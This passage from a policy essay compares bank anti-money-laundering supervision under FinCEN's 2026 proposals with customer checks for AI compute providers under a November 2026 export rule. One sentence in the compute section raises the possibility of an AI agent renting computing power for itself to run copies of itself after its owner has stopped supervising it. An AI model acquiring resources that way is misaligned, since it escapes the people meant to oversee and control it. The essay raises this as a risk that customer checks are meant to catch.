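To maintain the programme, the bank must implement it "in all material respects". Establishing is therefore about the programme's design, and maintaining is about whether staff follow it. For example, a bank with no procedure for checking import prices has a design problem, while a bank whose analysts ignore a good procedure has an implementation problem.

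The higher bar depends on the distinction between establishing a programme and implementing it. A bank that has properly established its programme would face no enforcement action by FinCEN over the programme requirement, and no significant supervisory action, "except with respect to a significant or systemic failure to implement" it. The next paragraph of the rule removes this protection for any failure to *establish* a programme. The protection does not cover criminal liability.

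A supervisory action counts as significant if the supervisor, in a written communication or formal decision, alleges a deficiency, says what it expects the bank to do about it, and contemplates "significant or programmatic" remedies. An examiner could still ask in writing for a missing passport copy, because that remedy is small. Observations, suggestions and informal comments are also outside the definition.

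In this scheme, FinCEN places the risk assessment under establishing, where there is no higher bar. The current programme rule for banks does not explicitly require a risk assessment, although examiners expect one. The draft would therefore expose a bank's judgement of risk to more legal challenge in one respect, because an examiner could cite a regulation instead of a manual.

### Whose judgement counts

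The draft protects firms' judgement mainly through the word "reasonably" and through FinCEN's explanation of the draft. FinCEN writes that firms know their customers and risks better than the government does, and that the draft does not contemplate "regulatory second-guessing" of their reasonable conclusions about specific risks. It says an examiner should not "substitute his or her own subjective judgment in place of the financial institution". FinCEN gives the same instruction to the bank's auditors. This is sensible because an auditor who demands extra checks can cause as much defensive work as an examiner.

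None of this is in the rule text. A bank could use the explanation to argue about what "reasonably designed" means, but no clause forbids an examiner from disagreeing with it.

FinCEN would still expect examiners to check whether the bank's allocation of staff and money follows from reasonably designed risk assessment processes. They would also check whether the bank has failed to deal with a shortage of resources that it knows or should know about, and that could stop the programme from working. These are mostly tests of process and coherence, so to fault a bank that rated everyone low-risk, the examiner would have to show that its rating method was unreasonable.

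The draft also contains something close to a safe harbour based on a bank's record. When FinCEN's director decides whether to act against a bank, or reviews another agency's plan to do so, the director must consider whether the bank has given "highly useful information" to law enforcement or done other innovative work with demonstrable results. This resembles Takáts's proposal, except that a good record is only one factor and does not guarantee immunity. The provision would work better if banks received feedback on their reports. FinCEN encourages banks to use any feedback they get from law enforcement, but the rule text does not require anyone to provide it.

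### One under-rated group of customers

Suppose the furniture importer's bank has 600 furniture importers among its 100,000 customers and rates all of them low-risk. An examiner thinks the group should be rated high-risk because of the danger of overpriced imports.

Under the present system, the examiner can treat the low rating as a deficiency whatever its cause. The agency can then send the bank a formal demand, known in the United States as a matter requiring attention, to re-rate the importers and repeat the checks on them. The programme rule does not require the agency to show that the deficiency is "significant or systemic". The bank can argue, but it will face the same supervisor again next year and will often find it easier to agree.

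If the April text became law, the result would depend on why the bank had rated the importers low.

| What the examiner finds | Probable treatment under the April text | Could the agency demand major changes? |
|---|---|---|
| The bank studied import prices, recorded its reasons and chose a low rating | Reasonable judgement | No, but the examiner could comment informally |
| The bank's own testers found overpricing, and the bank kept the low rating | Failure to establish | Yes |
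| The bank opened a trade-finance desk for importers and never updated its assessment | Failure to establish | Yes |
| The assessment rates importers high, but a data error gave them low ratings | Failure to implement | Only if the failure is significant or systemic |

The case of the ignored testers closely follows one of FinCEN's examples, in which a programme is not reasonably designed because the firm goes on treating a type of customer as low-risk after testing shows that it is high-risk. But FinCEN's list of typical *implementation* failures includes gaps in the risk assessment that leave higher risks "inadequately" covered. The bank's lawyers would cite that list to claim the protection of the higher bar, while the agency would cite the other example to argue that the bar did not apply. FinCEN wants the distinction to stop supervisors from confusing design failures with implementation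 failures, but a wrong risk rating can easily be either.

The data error is a simpler failure, much like the one that moved NatWest's gold dealer to low risk. Its size is harder to judge, because the text does not specify whether to count customers, money or the seriousness of the risk. The 600 importers are only 0.6% of the bank's customers, but they might send a third of its foreign payments. If the error had affected six importers who made ordinary payments, it would probably be one of the "isolated, technical, or immaterial" faults that FinCEN wants supervisors to stop pursuing.

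The bank that studied import prices gains the most. It has a written argument for its rating and some official support for the view that an examiner's disagreement alone is not enough to overturn that rating. It would lose this advantage if its own testers later found overpricing and it did nothing. A bank might respond by testing less, although the phrase "has reason to know" is meant partly to cover a bank that avoids finding out.

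### A gatekeeper for some banks

Before taking a significant supervisory action under powers delegated by FinCEN, an agency would have to give FinCEN at least 30 days' written notice, along with the relevant examination papers. The agency would have to consider any view FinCEN's director offered but would not have to follow it. The agency could shorten the notice period to deal with an unsafe practice.

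This is a limited version of having one lead authority. FinCEN estimates that 8,000 to 10,000 federal examiners have duties in this field, and no single office now sees all their serious criticisms before the banks do. FinCEN might notice that one agency treats a low rating for importers as a serious failure while another accepts it. But the notice requirement would apply only when an agency planned to act. If an examiner wrongly left a careless bank alone, FinCEN would receive no notice, so the procedure would be better at correcting harshness than leniency.

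The Federal Reserve, which supervises many state-chartered banks and the American branches of foreign ones, did not join the April proposals. On 7 July it announced its own draft, intended to align with them (Federal Reserve Board, 2026). The draft would apply to 858 institutions, according to Orrick's *Fed proposes risk-based BSA/AML program requirements for supervised banks* (2026). The draft includes the same "significant or systemic" test but omits the duty to consult FinCEN. WilmerHale's *Federal Reserve Follows (To a Degree) FinCEN and Other Banking Agencies* (2026) reports that the Board asked for comments on whether to add it, and that it was unclear whether the existing informal consultation would continue.

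Two banks with identical importers as customers could therefore face the same legal test but different procedures, depending on who supervised them, even though the reform is meant to make supervision more uniform. The arrangement would also leave out state regulators and criminal prosecutors.

The Board approved its draft six to one, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Governor Michael Barr voted against it, objecting to "a new, undefined standard" for formal demands and enforcement. He also thought the test might make it harder for the Board to show whether a bank was complying.

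Comments on the April proposals closed on 9 June, and comments on the Federal Reserve's proposal closed in early September. FinCEN intends its rule to take effect 12 months after it issues a final version, so on that timetable the new limits could not help a bank before the summer of 2027.

### The November proposal

A third draft, issued by FinCEN on 17 November 2026, would change how banks collect information on the beneficial owners of companies. It is open for comment until 19 January 2027, so it is not final. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes three changes.

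One proposal would make permanent an exemption that FinCEN granted in February. If the furniture importer opened a second account, the bank would not have to collect the same ownership information again. Changing the rule to remove this needless check would give the bank much more certainty than a general instruction to be proportionate.

Under another change, also a clear rule, banks could no longer accept an individual taxpayer identification number in place of a Social Security number when identifying a company's owner. This adds to what some owners must provide.

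The remaining change would confirm that a bank may ask about immigration status and permission to work when other risk factors justify it. The added discretion also creates uncertainty. WilmerHale warns that Congress, state authorities or a future administration may later question a bank's reasons for asking. A bank that does not ask might worry about its present supervisor. Permission to make a judgement gives a bank little protection if the people reviewing that judgement change.

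The FDIC's chairman, Travis Hill, welcomed the draft and said that greater flexibility would let banks concentrate on the greatest threats (FDIC, 2026). The information that banks collect has also become more important, because the administration had already eliminated most reporting of beneficial owners in the United States (Sanneh, 2026).

### Are the new terms any clearer?

The April text defines "effective" as established and maintained, but the uncertainty now lies in "reasonably designed", "all material respects" and "significant or systemic". FinCEN asks commenters in two questions whether banks need a clearer explanation of a significant or systemic failure, and the Federal Reserve asks much the same thing. In Kaplow's terms, the agencies have written one standard for the bank's conduct and another for when a supervisor may act on it.

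FinCEN considered defining an effective programme more exactly by listing its attributes. It accepted that this would reduce uncertainty and help firms plan, but rejected the idea because a list would give firms of different sizes less flexibility and might encourage "paper programs", which satisfy the text without stopping crime. Some commenters on the 2024 draft wanted formal definitions to make the terms clearer, while others preferred principles or examples.

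FinCEN's examples narrow the terms somewhat. FinCEN also gives commenters one assurance they had asked for, that an effective programme need not be perfect. It writes that no firm can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction, and that minor instances of abuse do not make a programme ineffective. An examiner who finds one launderer among the 600 importers would therefore need more evidence to find the bank's programme ineffective, but FinCEN does not specify whether ten launderers would be enough.

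### Would careless banks escape?

A higher bar also protects a bank that makes many moderate mistakes through neglect. Supervisors might have to wait until the mistakes add up to a systemic failure, and more criminal money would pass through the bank in the meantime. Early written warnings played a large part in all four of the British and American cases described earlier. Under the April text, many such warnings would count as significant supervisory actions and so have to meet the higher bar.

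FinCEN answers that appointing an officer and writing policies is not enough to earn a bank protection. The bank must design a reasonable programme and keep it up to date, and it is not protected if it ignores signs of trouble. A bank that outgrew its controls, as Monzo did, could lose its protection altogether, because FinCEN treats a bank that doesn't update its programme after a significant change in risk as having failed to establish one.

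The American cases suggest that the worst offenders would gain little. The higher bar covers only actions based on the programme requirement, so it would not have affected the findings that TD Bank and Bank of America reported suspicious transactions late or not at all, or the finding about Bank of America's due diligence on foreign banks, which rests on a separate regulation. It would have applied to the findings about TD Bank's unmonitored payments and Bank of America's alert thresholds, but both would probably have met it. FinCEN's examples of failure to implement include monitoring systems that miss "material volumes or types of transactions", which closely describes TD Bank, and the OCC had already called Bank of America's failure systemic. The reform would matter most for smaller disputes, which outsiders rarely see.

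### Would cautious banks relax?

The law firm Orrick points out in *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) that the essential structure of a bank's obligations would stay the same, so it is unclear whether banks would change their programmes or use their resources differently. FinCEN itself expects the total change in costs to be hard to distinguish from zero, since banks would spend about the same amount but put the money to better use.

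Informal comments are one reason for doubt. They fall outside the definition of a significant action, so an examiner could make them without meeting the higher bar or consulting FinCEN. But FinCEN lists them among the ways a bank might learn that its programme is failing, and says that a bank which does not reasonably address such warnings risks formal action. If the examiner remarks that 600 low-risk importers seems a lot, a nervous compliance officer will re-rate them, because the remark could later become evidence.

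Fines are another reason. Within months of proposing the higher bar, FinCEN penalised UBS's American brokerage and then Bank of America. These penalties don't contradict the April draft, because they concerned past conduct and long-running failures, and the draft was never meant to abolish large penalties. But a bank's managers notice the size of a fine more easily than the legal test behind it.

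Reporting would change least. The duty to report suspicious payments is separate from the programme requirement, so the higher bar does not cover a bank's failure to report one. The cost of filing a weak report and the possible fine for missing a real case would be about the same as before. Takáts's explanation of excessive reporting would therefore still apply, except that a bank known for useful reports might now receive some leniency.

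The April text does a little to discourage needless checks on customers. It requires a bank to direct more attention to higher-risk customers than to lower-risk ones, so an examiner could object if the bank ran identical full checks on everyone. The higher bar would not apply to this objection because it concerns the programme's design. FATF's 2025 revision moved in the same direction by asking supervisors to make sure that firms act proportionately. But a bank could satisfy the American wording by keeping full checks for everyone and adding more for high-risk customers. There is no specific penalty for excessive checks, and an examiner has little to gain by asking a bank to do less.

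### Europe's common score

The EU is trying to make the standard clearer by having supervisors calculate risk the same way. By contrast, FinCEN lists what a risk assessment must cover in the April draft but prescribes no method. It accepts that a small local bank may rely partly on what its staff know about their customers.

A common method would settle the earlier disagreement over which weights to use for the furniture importer. If an authority published the weights and the cut-off, the bank, its examiner and a bank in another country would all get the same answer. The authority could then see which banks had unusual results and ask why.

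The agreed answer could still be wrong. If the published weights set the risk of young companies too high, every bank that used them would over-check young importers, and comparing the banks would not reveal the mistake because they would all make it. Under the American approach, banks would make different mistakes, and some might notice a risk that the authority had missed, but they would find it harder to prove to an examiner that they were right.

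If banks copy the EU supervisors' factors to avoid arguments, staff may spend their time filling in the fields that affect the score, which would bring back much of the box-ticking that the risk-based approach was supposed to end. An authority could limit this by changing the weights when new evidence arrived and by rewarding banks that found risks outside the model. But frequent changes would reduce the score's main attraction, its predictability.

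Publishing decisions would make the standard clearer without going back to rules. An authority could describe real disputes without naming the banks, explaining what each bank knew about its importers, why it rated them low-risk, and why the supervisor accepted or rejected the rating. Banks could compare their own situations with the decided cases, and examiners would have to explain any departure from them. FinCEN would be well placed to publish these decisions, since it would see the papers for every significant action that the three consulting agencies planned under its delegated powers. The April text does not require it to publish anything about those actions.

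## Which risk indicators would fit customers of computing power?

For years, American export law restricted who could buy advanced AI chips abroad but not who could rent them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, held in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing capacity over a network fell outside its rules, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not import a chip without a licence could therefore rent the same chip in another country. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this gap, and under it exporters and data centres are expected to check their customers much as banks do.

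### Earlier proposals and red flags

The fullest plan for such checks predates the rule. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require compute providers to vet their largest customers, with banking as the model. The checks would apply once a customer's total use passed a set number of arithmetic operations. Egan and Heim suggested starting at about the amount needed to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which only a handful of models had reached at the time. A provider could work out a customer's total from its own bills, because it charges for each chip by the hour. It might set warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, and it would cut off any customer that reached 100% without having passed the checks.

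The provider would verify the customer's registration, directors and beneficial owners, ask in general terms what the computing was for, and look into anyone to whom the customer sublet it. It would also report customers that matched a high-risk profile written by the government. The factors that Egan and Heim suggested for this profile include:

- a place on a US sanctions or export-control list;
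- strong links to a country of concern, for example through owners, board members, managers' research posts, IP addresses or large data transfers;
- money from an unclear source;
- a base in a country on FATF's high-risk list;
- a request for far more computing than today's leading models need.

Some of these indicators come directly from banking and fit customers of computing power less well. FATF's high-risk list, which in August 2023 consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar, concerns financial crime and gives a provider very little information about who might misuse an AI model.

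Egan and Heim also suggested combining their plan with an existing one. In 2021 an executive order told the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers verify their customers' identities, as a defence against hackers. The department's draft rules, published in January 2024, would have required providers to write their own risk-based procedures for verifying foreign customers and those customers' owners, and to make their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalised the draft when the administration changed in January 2025, and President Trump then revoked the 2023 order that had called for the reports on AI training.

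The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025 added a red flag to the Bureau's list for exporters. It covered providers whose services would help train an AI model subject to export controls, depending on where the customer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters. Providers could apply the red flag only if they knew what the customer was training. The Bureau never enforced the wider rule and has now rescinded most of it.

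Guidance from May 2025 was about chips that reach China through other countries, so its red flags suit companies that sell hardware better than those that rent out computing power. For example, an exporter should be suspicious of a data centre that cannot show it has the power and cooling to run the machines it has ordered. A customer that only rents computing power does not need its own power supply or cooling, but a provider could check for both when a reseller claims to have its own data centre.

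In September 2025 the Bureau extended the restrictions on companies on two of its lists to any foreign company that those companies own by 50% or more, and gave exporters an "affirmative responsibility" to find out about such ownership, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025). It soon suspended the change for a year, until 9 November 2026. Kharon, which sells compliance data, explains that listed companies' stakes are added together, so two with 30% and 25% of a customer would bring it under the restrictions. Below the 50% rule, the Bureau again left a standard, under which a significant minority stake or a shared director is only a red flag.

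US export rules already require some chip buyers, including Chinese data centres, to vet their own customers. In January 2026 the Bureau began considering licences for certain chips sold to China, on condition that the recipient use "rigorous" checks to keep unauthorised people from reaching the chips remotely (Federal Register (2026)). Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains that the main concern is parties on US prohibited lists or with ties to foreign militaries.

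### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export or transfer advanced AI chips if the exporter has "knowledge" that a data centre will use them to give certain customers a significant volume of computing power. These customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The Bureau decides applications case by case. According to its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to prevent companies from getting around existing controls through data centres in third countries.

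According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold for "significant" is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the US measure of a chip's computing power. The count covers a single data centre or several "linked" ones, which their operator networks to share work as a unified whole.

"Knowledge" is much less exact. In American export law it includes being aware that something is highly probable, and the authorities can infer it if someone consciously disregarded the facts or avoided learning them. Suppose an exporter sells 1,000 chips to a data centre in Norway. The exporter can calculate the chips' TPP in a minute. If the data centre has already signed a tenant with a Chinese parent company, the exporter's position is also clear. But if the data centre mentions only that "several Asian technology companies" are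 interested, the exporter has to decide how many questions to ask, and the Bureau may decide years later that it asked too few.

In Kaplow's terms, the Bureau has combined a rule about quantity with a standard about the exporter's state of mind, and red flags connect the two. Dorsey's *Commerce Extends US Export Control Restrictions* (2025) notes, in discussing the 50% ownership test, that the authorities treat control by a listed company as a red flag that could lead them to impute knowledge to the exporter. An exporter that noticed the red flag and did nothing would risk that finding, and one that never looked might too.

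The duty continues after the sale. If the Norwegian data centre later begins to serve such customers above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if it took no part in the original export. Data centres that already served them at that level before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster adds that the Bureau makes disputable claims about whether some earlier arrangements of this kind were legal. This resembles bank supervisors judging old decisions by new expectations.

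The rule is in force but open to comment until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests commenting on the threshold and the method of adding up sites. One question is whether different customers' chips are counted together. If they are, three Chinese-owned customers with 300 chips each could put a data centre over the threshold, although none would exceed it alone.

### What 12,000,000 TPP can do

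A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100, a chip that AI developers have used widely, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

The threshold is therefore about 758 of these chips. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, a customer could rent that many for about $13 million a year, which a well-funded start-up can afford.

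TPP measures speed, whereas Egan and Heim's threshold is a total. To get from one to the other, write n for the number of chips, p for the operations each can perform per second, u for the share of that speed the customer achieves in practice, and t for the time in seconds. The total is

C = n × p × u × t.

Suppose the customer wants to run 10²⁶ operations, the amount at which the revoked 2023 order required developers to report a training run. At 40% utilisation, 758 chips perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ useful operations per second, so they would need roughly 10.6 years. Finishing in 90 days would require about 32,500 chips, or 43 times the threshold.

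The November threshold is far below the scale of a 10²⁶ training run. A low threshold makes some sense because the Bureau wants to restrict running advanced models as well as training them, and a company can serve a model to many users with far fewer chips than it took to train. But exceeding a threshold this low is little evidence that a customer is training a new model.

The two measures also flag different customers. A customer that rents 800 chips for a weekend exceeds 12,000,000 TPP but performs only about 5 × 10²² operations, a two-thousandth of 10²⁶. With 700 chips rented for years, a customer would stay below the TPP threshold while its total operations kept growing.

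A provider can get the number of chips and the hours from its bills, but not the utilisation, u. If it assumes full utilisation when the customer achieves 40%, its estimate of the total will be two and a half times the true figure. The estimate also depends on the number format the customer uses. An H100 can do about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, although its TPP is the same for both, so a customer that trained in the shorter format could halve the 10.6 years.

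### The banking factors, applied to computing

Each factor that banks use to judge a customer has a counterpart in computing.

| Banking factor | Counterpart in computing | What the provider can observe | What can mislead it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer type and ownership | The company's age, business, owners and funding | Registers and the customer's own papers | Shell companies, stakes just under a limit |
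| Country | Headquarters of the customer and its ultimate parent | Registered and billing addresses, IP addresses | Foreign subsidiaries, rerouted connections |
| Product | Number and type of chips, and how they are connected | The order | Orders split between providers |
| Delivery channel | Direct contract, online sign-up or reseller | Who signed and who pays | A reseller that does not name its customers |
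| Behaviour | Changes in use over time | Chip-hours and data volumes | Encrypted jobs, harmless bursts of work |

Ownership is the factor that transfers most easily. Egan and Heim note that a company will already have the papers because its bank has asked for them. The weaknesses of ownership checks transfer too. A provider that rents to the furniture importer's opaque foreign shareholder would have the same trouble finding the person behind it as the importer's bank did. Egan and Heim hoped that an American register of beneficial owners, due to start in January 2024, would make shell companies less useful, but the government has since dropped most of that reporting.

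A customer can also arrange its ownership to stay just below a fixed limit. If listed companies hold 49% of a customer, the 50% test does not catch it, and the provider has to decide how to interpret the red flag. Banks' experience suggests that some providers will drop such customers and others will find reasons to keep them.

Egan and Heim raise the possibility that the customer is an AI agent acquiring computing power for itself, for instance to run copies, which is an identity problem that banking lacks. They want checks that a legitimate legal entity is behind every account. A registered company with a verified owner would formally meet this requirement even if the owner had stopped supervising the agent.

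A customer's country is a different kind of indicator for a provider of computing power than for a bank. A bank treats a secretive jurisdiction as a clue to a crime it cannot see. Under the November rule, the location of the headquarters is part of the legal test, so a provider is looking for a fact that someone could in principle confirm. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026) describes May 2026 guidance that applies the same principle to chip sales. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Ireland, for example, needs a licence as its parent would.

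An Irish registration number and bank account are therefore not enough, and a provider has to follow the chain of owners to the top. IP addresses are easy to collect but are a weaker indicator, because a customer can route its connection through another country. They also produce false alarms, since a Danish engineer who logs in from a conference in Shanghai looks much like a customer in Shanghai in the records. Using managers' links to foreign research institutions as an indicator would flag many ordinary university departments.

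A provider knows most about the product, since it has to install what the customer orders. Egan and Heim expected most customers to use either very little computing power or a great deal, because the largest AI projects need orders of magnitude more than ordinary ones. They also pointed out that an order worth tens of millions of dollars normally goes through a sales team, so a provider would know about such a customer in advance.

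A customer could try to avoid a threshold by splitting its order, as depositors did with the 10,000-dollar reporting line. One that wanted 32,500 chips could in theory take 700 each from 47 providers. In practice, the chips have to exchange data constantly during training, and Egan and Heim note that developers therefore prefer one large, tightly connected cluster. Splitting may be getting easier. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that limits on power and cooling are pushing the largest clusters beyond single data centres, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to join sites in different regions.

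Those networks connect sites that cooperate with one another. A customer hiding from 47 competing providers would have to build the links without any of them noticing, which is much harder. The November rule counts linked data centres together, so a customer could not avoid it by splitting an order among one operator's connected sites, but splitting the order among different operators might still work. Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information about customers, perhaps with a cryptographic method that reveals only the names two providers have in common. American competition law may restrict such sharing, and matching names would miss a buyer that used a different name with each provider.

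Resellers make it harder to tell how much computing power one customer controls, even when nobody is trying to hide it. A provider may have a contract for 2,000 chips with one reseller, who divides them among ten companies. If the same person owns four of those companies, possibly neither the provider nor the reseller would notice, because the provider sees only one large customer and the reseller sees ten small ones. The November rule covers "indirect" access, so the provider cannot check only the reseller.

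Banking offers a partial answer, since correspondent banks must examine the controls of the foreign banks they serve. A provider could likewise test how a reseller checks its customers. The 2024 draft and the licence conditions for chips sold to China both rely on providers being able to do this. The approach works only as well as the weakest reseller in the chain, and resellers have a commercial reason to withhold their customer lists from a provider that might approach those customers directly.

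A computing provider can learn less from a customer's behaviour than a bank can, because a bank can see a payment's sender, recipient and often its reason, while a provider sees how many chips a job uses and for how long. Egan and Heim propose watching for use that does not match the customer's stated purpose, such as a company that said it would run a finished model but appears to be training one. The arrangement of the chips and the pattern of chip-hours may help distinguish training from running a model, although both training and heavy everyday use need a lot of computing.

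Some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to see a customer's data. It hides the content of a job but not its size. Buying it would be a poor red flag in itself, because a hospital, for example, has good reasons to do so. Egan and Heim say that even without such encryption, privacy and confidentiality clauses normally keep a provider from looking at what a customer is doing.

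### Three applicants

Suppose a provider in Norway uses the bank's scoring method, with the first invented set of weights and the same cut-offs. A long-established Canadian university wants 1,000 H100s for three months under a direct contract. A two-year-old start-up wants 200 through a reseller. A company registered last month, with unclear owners, applies online for 700. None of them has used any computing yet, so the provider cannot score their behaviour.

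| Factor | Weight | University | Start-up | New company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer type and ownership | 30% | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Country | 30% | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Product | 25% | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Delivery channel | 15% | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | | **1.75** | **2.75** | **3.60** |
| Tier | | Low | Medium | High |

The university places the largest order and gets the lightest checks. This is reasonable under the November rule, because a Canadian public university needs no licence however many chips it rents. It is less reasonable if the provider worries about what people do with the chips. A university account may serve hundreds of students, visitors and partner laboratories, so the provider knows little about the users even though it knows the university well. The provider could automatically send every order above a certain size to the high tier, just as banks automatically treat ministers of foreign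 governments as high-risk, so the university would face the same checks as a shell company.

The provider can score the start-up only if it knows about the start-up, and often only the reseller does. If the provider treated unknown users as high-risk, as the Wolfsberg Group's example does with unknown answers, it would put every customer of a reseller in the high tier. If it scored the reseller instead, it would be rating a company that will never use the chips.

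The new company is in the high tier under either set of invented weights, so the provider asks who owns it. Suppose its parent company is in Shanghai. Seven hundred H100s come to about 11.1 million TPP, and if this is the provider's only such customer, the November rule requires no licence. It would require one if the company asked for 60 more chips. The company is therefore high-risk under the scoring method but just below the legal threshold, and the provider has to decide whether to accept it and consider why it asked for 700 chips.

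These scores are guesses, even more than a bank's would be, because providers have no record of past cases to help them judge whether a month-old company should score a 5 or a 3.

### What a large order indicates

Egan and Heim chose a threshold in operations because, at the time, more computing typically meant a more capable model. They warned that better algorithms would let developers reach the same capability with less computing, so the government would need to review the threshold regularly and perhaps lower it. The government might also raise the threshold if society became better at coping with AI.

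They also expected the computing power that developers use for training to keep doubling every six to 12 months, which would bring more developers over a fixed threshold. More efficient training methods have the opposite effect. If a model takes 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations to train and a new method halves that, the next developer can match the model with 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations and stay under a threshold of 10²⁶ for a single training run.

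A threshold on everything a customer rents would be harder to evade. Egan and Heim estimate that a developer's total use can be two to four times what the final training run needs, because of earlier trials. A developer that trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations might therefore use up to 2 × 10²⁶ in total. But the total also includes harmless work, and a company that trained twenty small models could exceed the threshold as readily as one that trained a single large one.

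Suppose the computing needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. Something that takes 32,500 H100s and 90 days today would take about 10,800 H100s for the same period next year, 3,600 the year after and 1,200 the year after that. The November threshold of 758 chips would be enough after about three years and five months, or after just over two years if the requirement fell to a sixth each year. So a threshold that is too low to indicate a frontier model now could be enough for today's frontier capability before long.

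Lowering a threshold to keep pace brings in more customers who do ordinary work each time. That weakens the argument that only a few wealthy companies would bear the burden, which was part of Egan and Heim's case for light regulation.

A relative measure stays useful for longer. One suggested risk factor is a request for much more computing power than leading models currently need. This threshold changes as developers become more efficient, and it still identifies the few customers attempting something larger than anyone has tried. But it works poorly for customers who use this year's methods to match last year's leading models, and those may be the customers a government worries about most.

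### Who the customer is and what it does

Nearly all of these indicators concern the customer's identity. That suits an export control such as the November rule, which depends on where a company has its headquarters and how much computing it gets. A provider could comply fully with the rule without learning what any customer was doing.

It suits other dangers much less. Egan and Heim acknowledge that some specialised models raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons without needing massive amounts of computing power. They leave these models out because a threshold low enough to include them would cover too many customers to be useful. A domestic company with a clean register entry and 20 chips would score low on every factor in the table above, whatever it was designing. A Chinese-owned retailer would score high even if it used its chips to recommend products to shoppers.

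| | Ordinary use | Dangerous use |
|---|---|---|
| Customer looks safe | Most customers | Identity checks miss it |
| Customer looks risky | Identity checks burden it | Identity checks may catch it for the wrong reason |

The Bureau recognised the retailer's case and exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as those of online shops and social media companies. The exemption is the only part of the threshold test that depends on use, and it gives customers a reason to describe their work as a recommender system. A provider can ask for a written statement and check whether the customer has a shop. But a social media company may train both a recommender and a language model on the same kind of chips. If it encrypts its jobs, the provider has little except chip-hours and network layout to tell the two apart.

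Egan and Heim hoped that technical work would narrow this gap. They suggested studying whether traffic between chips could be used to distinguish training from everyday use. They also mentioned a "proof of training", which would let a customer show how it had used its computing power without revealing its data or model. Either would help confirm a customer's account of what kind of work it was doing, but somebody would still have to test a newly trained model to find out whether it was dangerous.

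## Would compute providers over-comply too?

A November 2026 Bureau of Industry and Security rule requires data centres to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on any direct or indirect ownership from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. No one has yet decided what counts as robust. Banks facing that kind of uncertainty have filed needless reports and turned away lawful customers, but they did so under supervisors who examine them regularly, which compute providers do not yet have.

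### What a supervisor would have to judge

An examiner visiting the Norwegian provider from the earlier example could quickly check its TPP calculations and whether it had identified each customer's ultimate owners. She would find it harder to judge whether the provider should have doubted a customer that called its work a recommender system, or should have noticed that one person owned four of a reseller's ten customers. For that, she would have to read records of chip use and know which patterns fit which kind of work, a skill that bank examiners and export officers have rarely needed.

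She could test the provider's process, and whether its checks match its own risk ratings, much as she would at a bank. Comparing the provider with its peers would help less, because there are few large providers and their businesses differ. One may rent to thousands of small companies and another almost entirely to a single customer.

A supervisor would learn least from past misuse. Suppose that providers worldwide have 1,000 large customers, that five of them hide a Chinese parent company, and that one of the five is discovered. Nearly every provider would then have a clean record, whether its checks were good or bad. Most of the customers who suffered from extra caution would also be honest. A check that caught 90% of the hidden parents and wrongly flagged 5% of the other customers would flag about 54 customers, of whom only four or five would have a hidden Chinese parent.

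### Who could do the supervising?

The Bureau comes closest to having a supervisor's powers. It grants licences, can inspect exporters' records and can fine companies or cut them off from American technology. A data centre that applies for a licence has its customer reviewed before the chips arrive, but a provider that decides it needs no licence will not normally hear from the Bureau until somebody suspects a breach. A bank meets its examiners even when nobody suspects one. Those visits cause some of the defensive paperwork, but they are also how a bank learns what its supervisor expects.

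Most of the data centres in question are also outside the United States, and American officials generally need the host government's cooperation to visit them. The Bureau could make access a condition of a licence, but this would cover only companies that applied for one. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that teaches AI safety, wrote that the AI industry had no scheme of bank-style customer checks. The November rule has since created a duty to check customers, but its summary includes nothing about routine examinations.

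A small office could plausibly supervise the largest compute providers. FinCEN estimates that the United States has roughly one federal examiner with anti-money-laundering duties for each bank and credit union. If there were 60 large providers and examining each took four people six weeks a year, the work would require 1,440 person-weeks, or about 32 full-time examiners. The number of providers and the examination time are invented, and resellers would add many more firms. The office would also have to compete with the providers to hire people who understand large computing clusters.

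The news about the Bureau is discouraging, although much of it comes from critics. CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026) reports that some former officials described "chaos" in the department and alleged that it had failed to act on evidence of smuggling. Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* reports that members of both parties have objected to proposed cuts to the Bureau's budget. Bennet's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security* (2026) describes a bill that would reform the Bureau's licensing and set up technical advisory committees, which could supply some of the missing expertise.

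The Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The officials who must answer a data centre's questions about the rule may therefore not be the ones who wrote it.

### Are the conditions the same as in banking?

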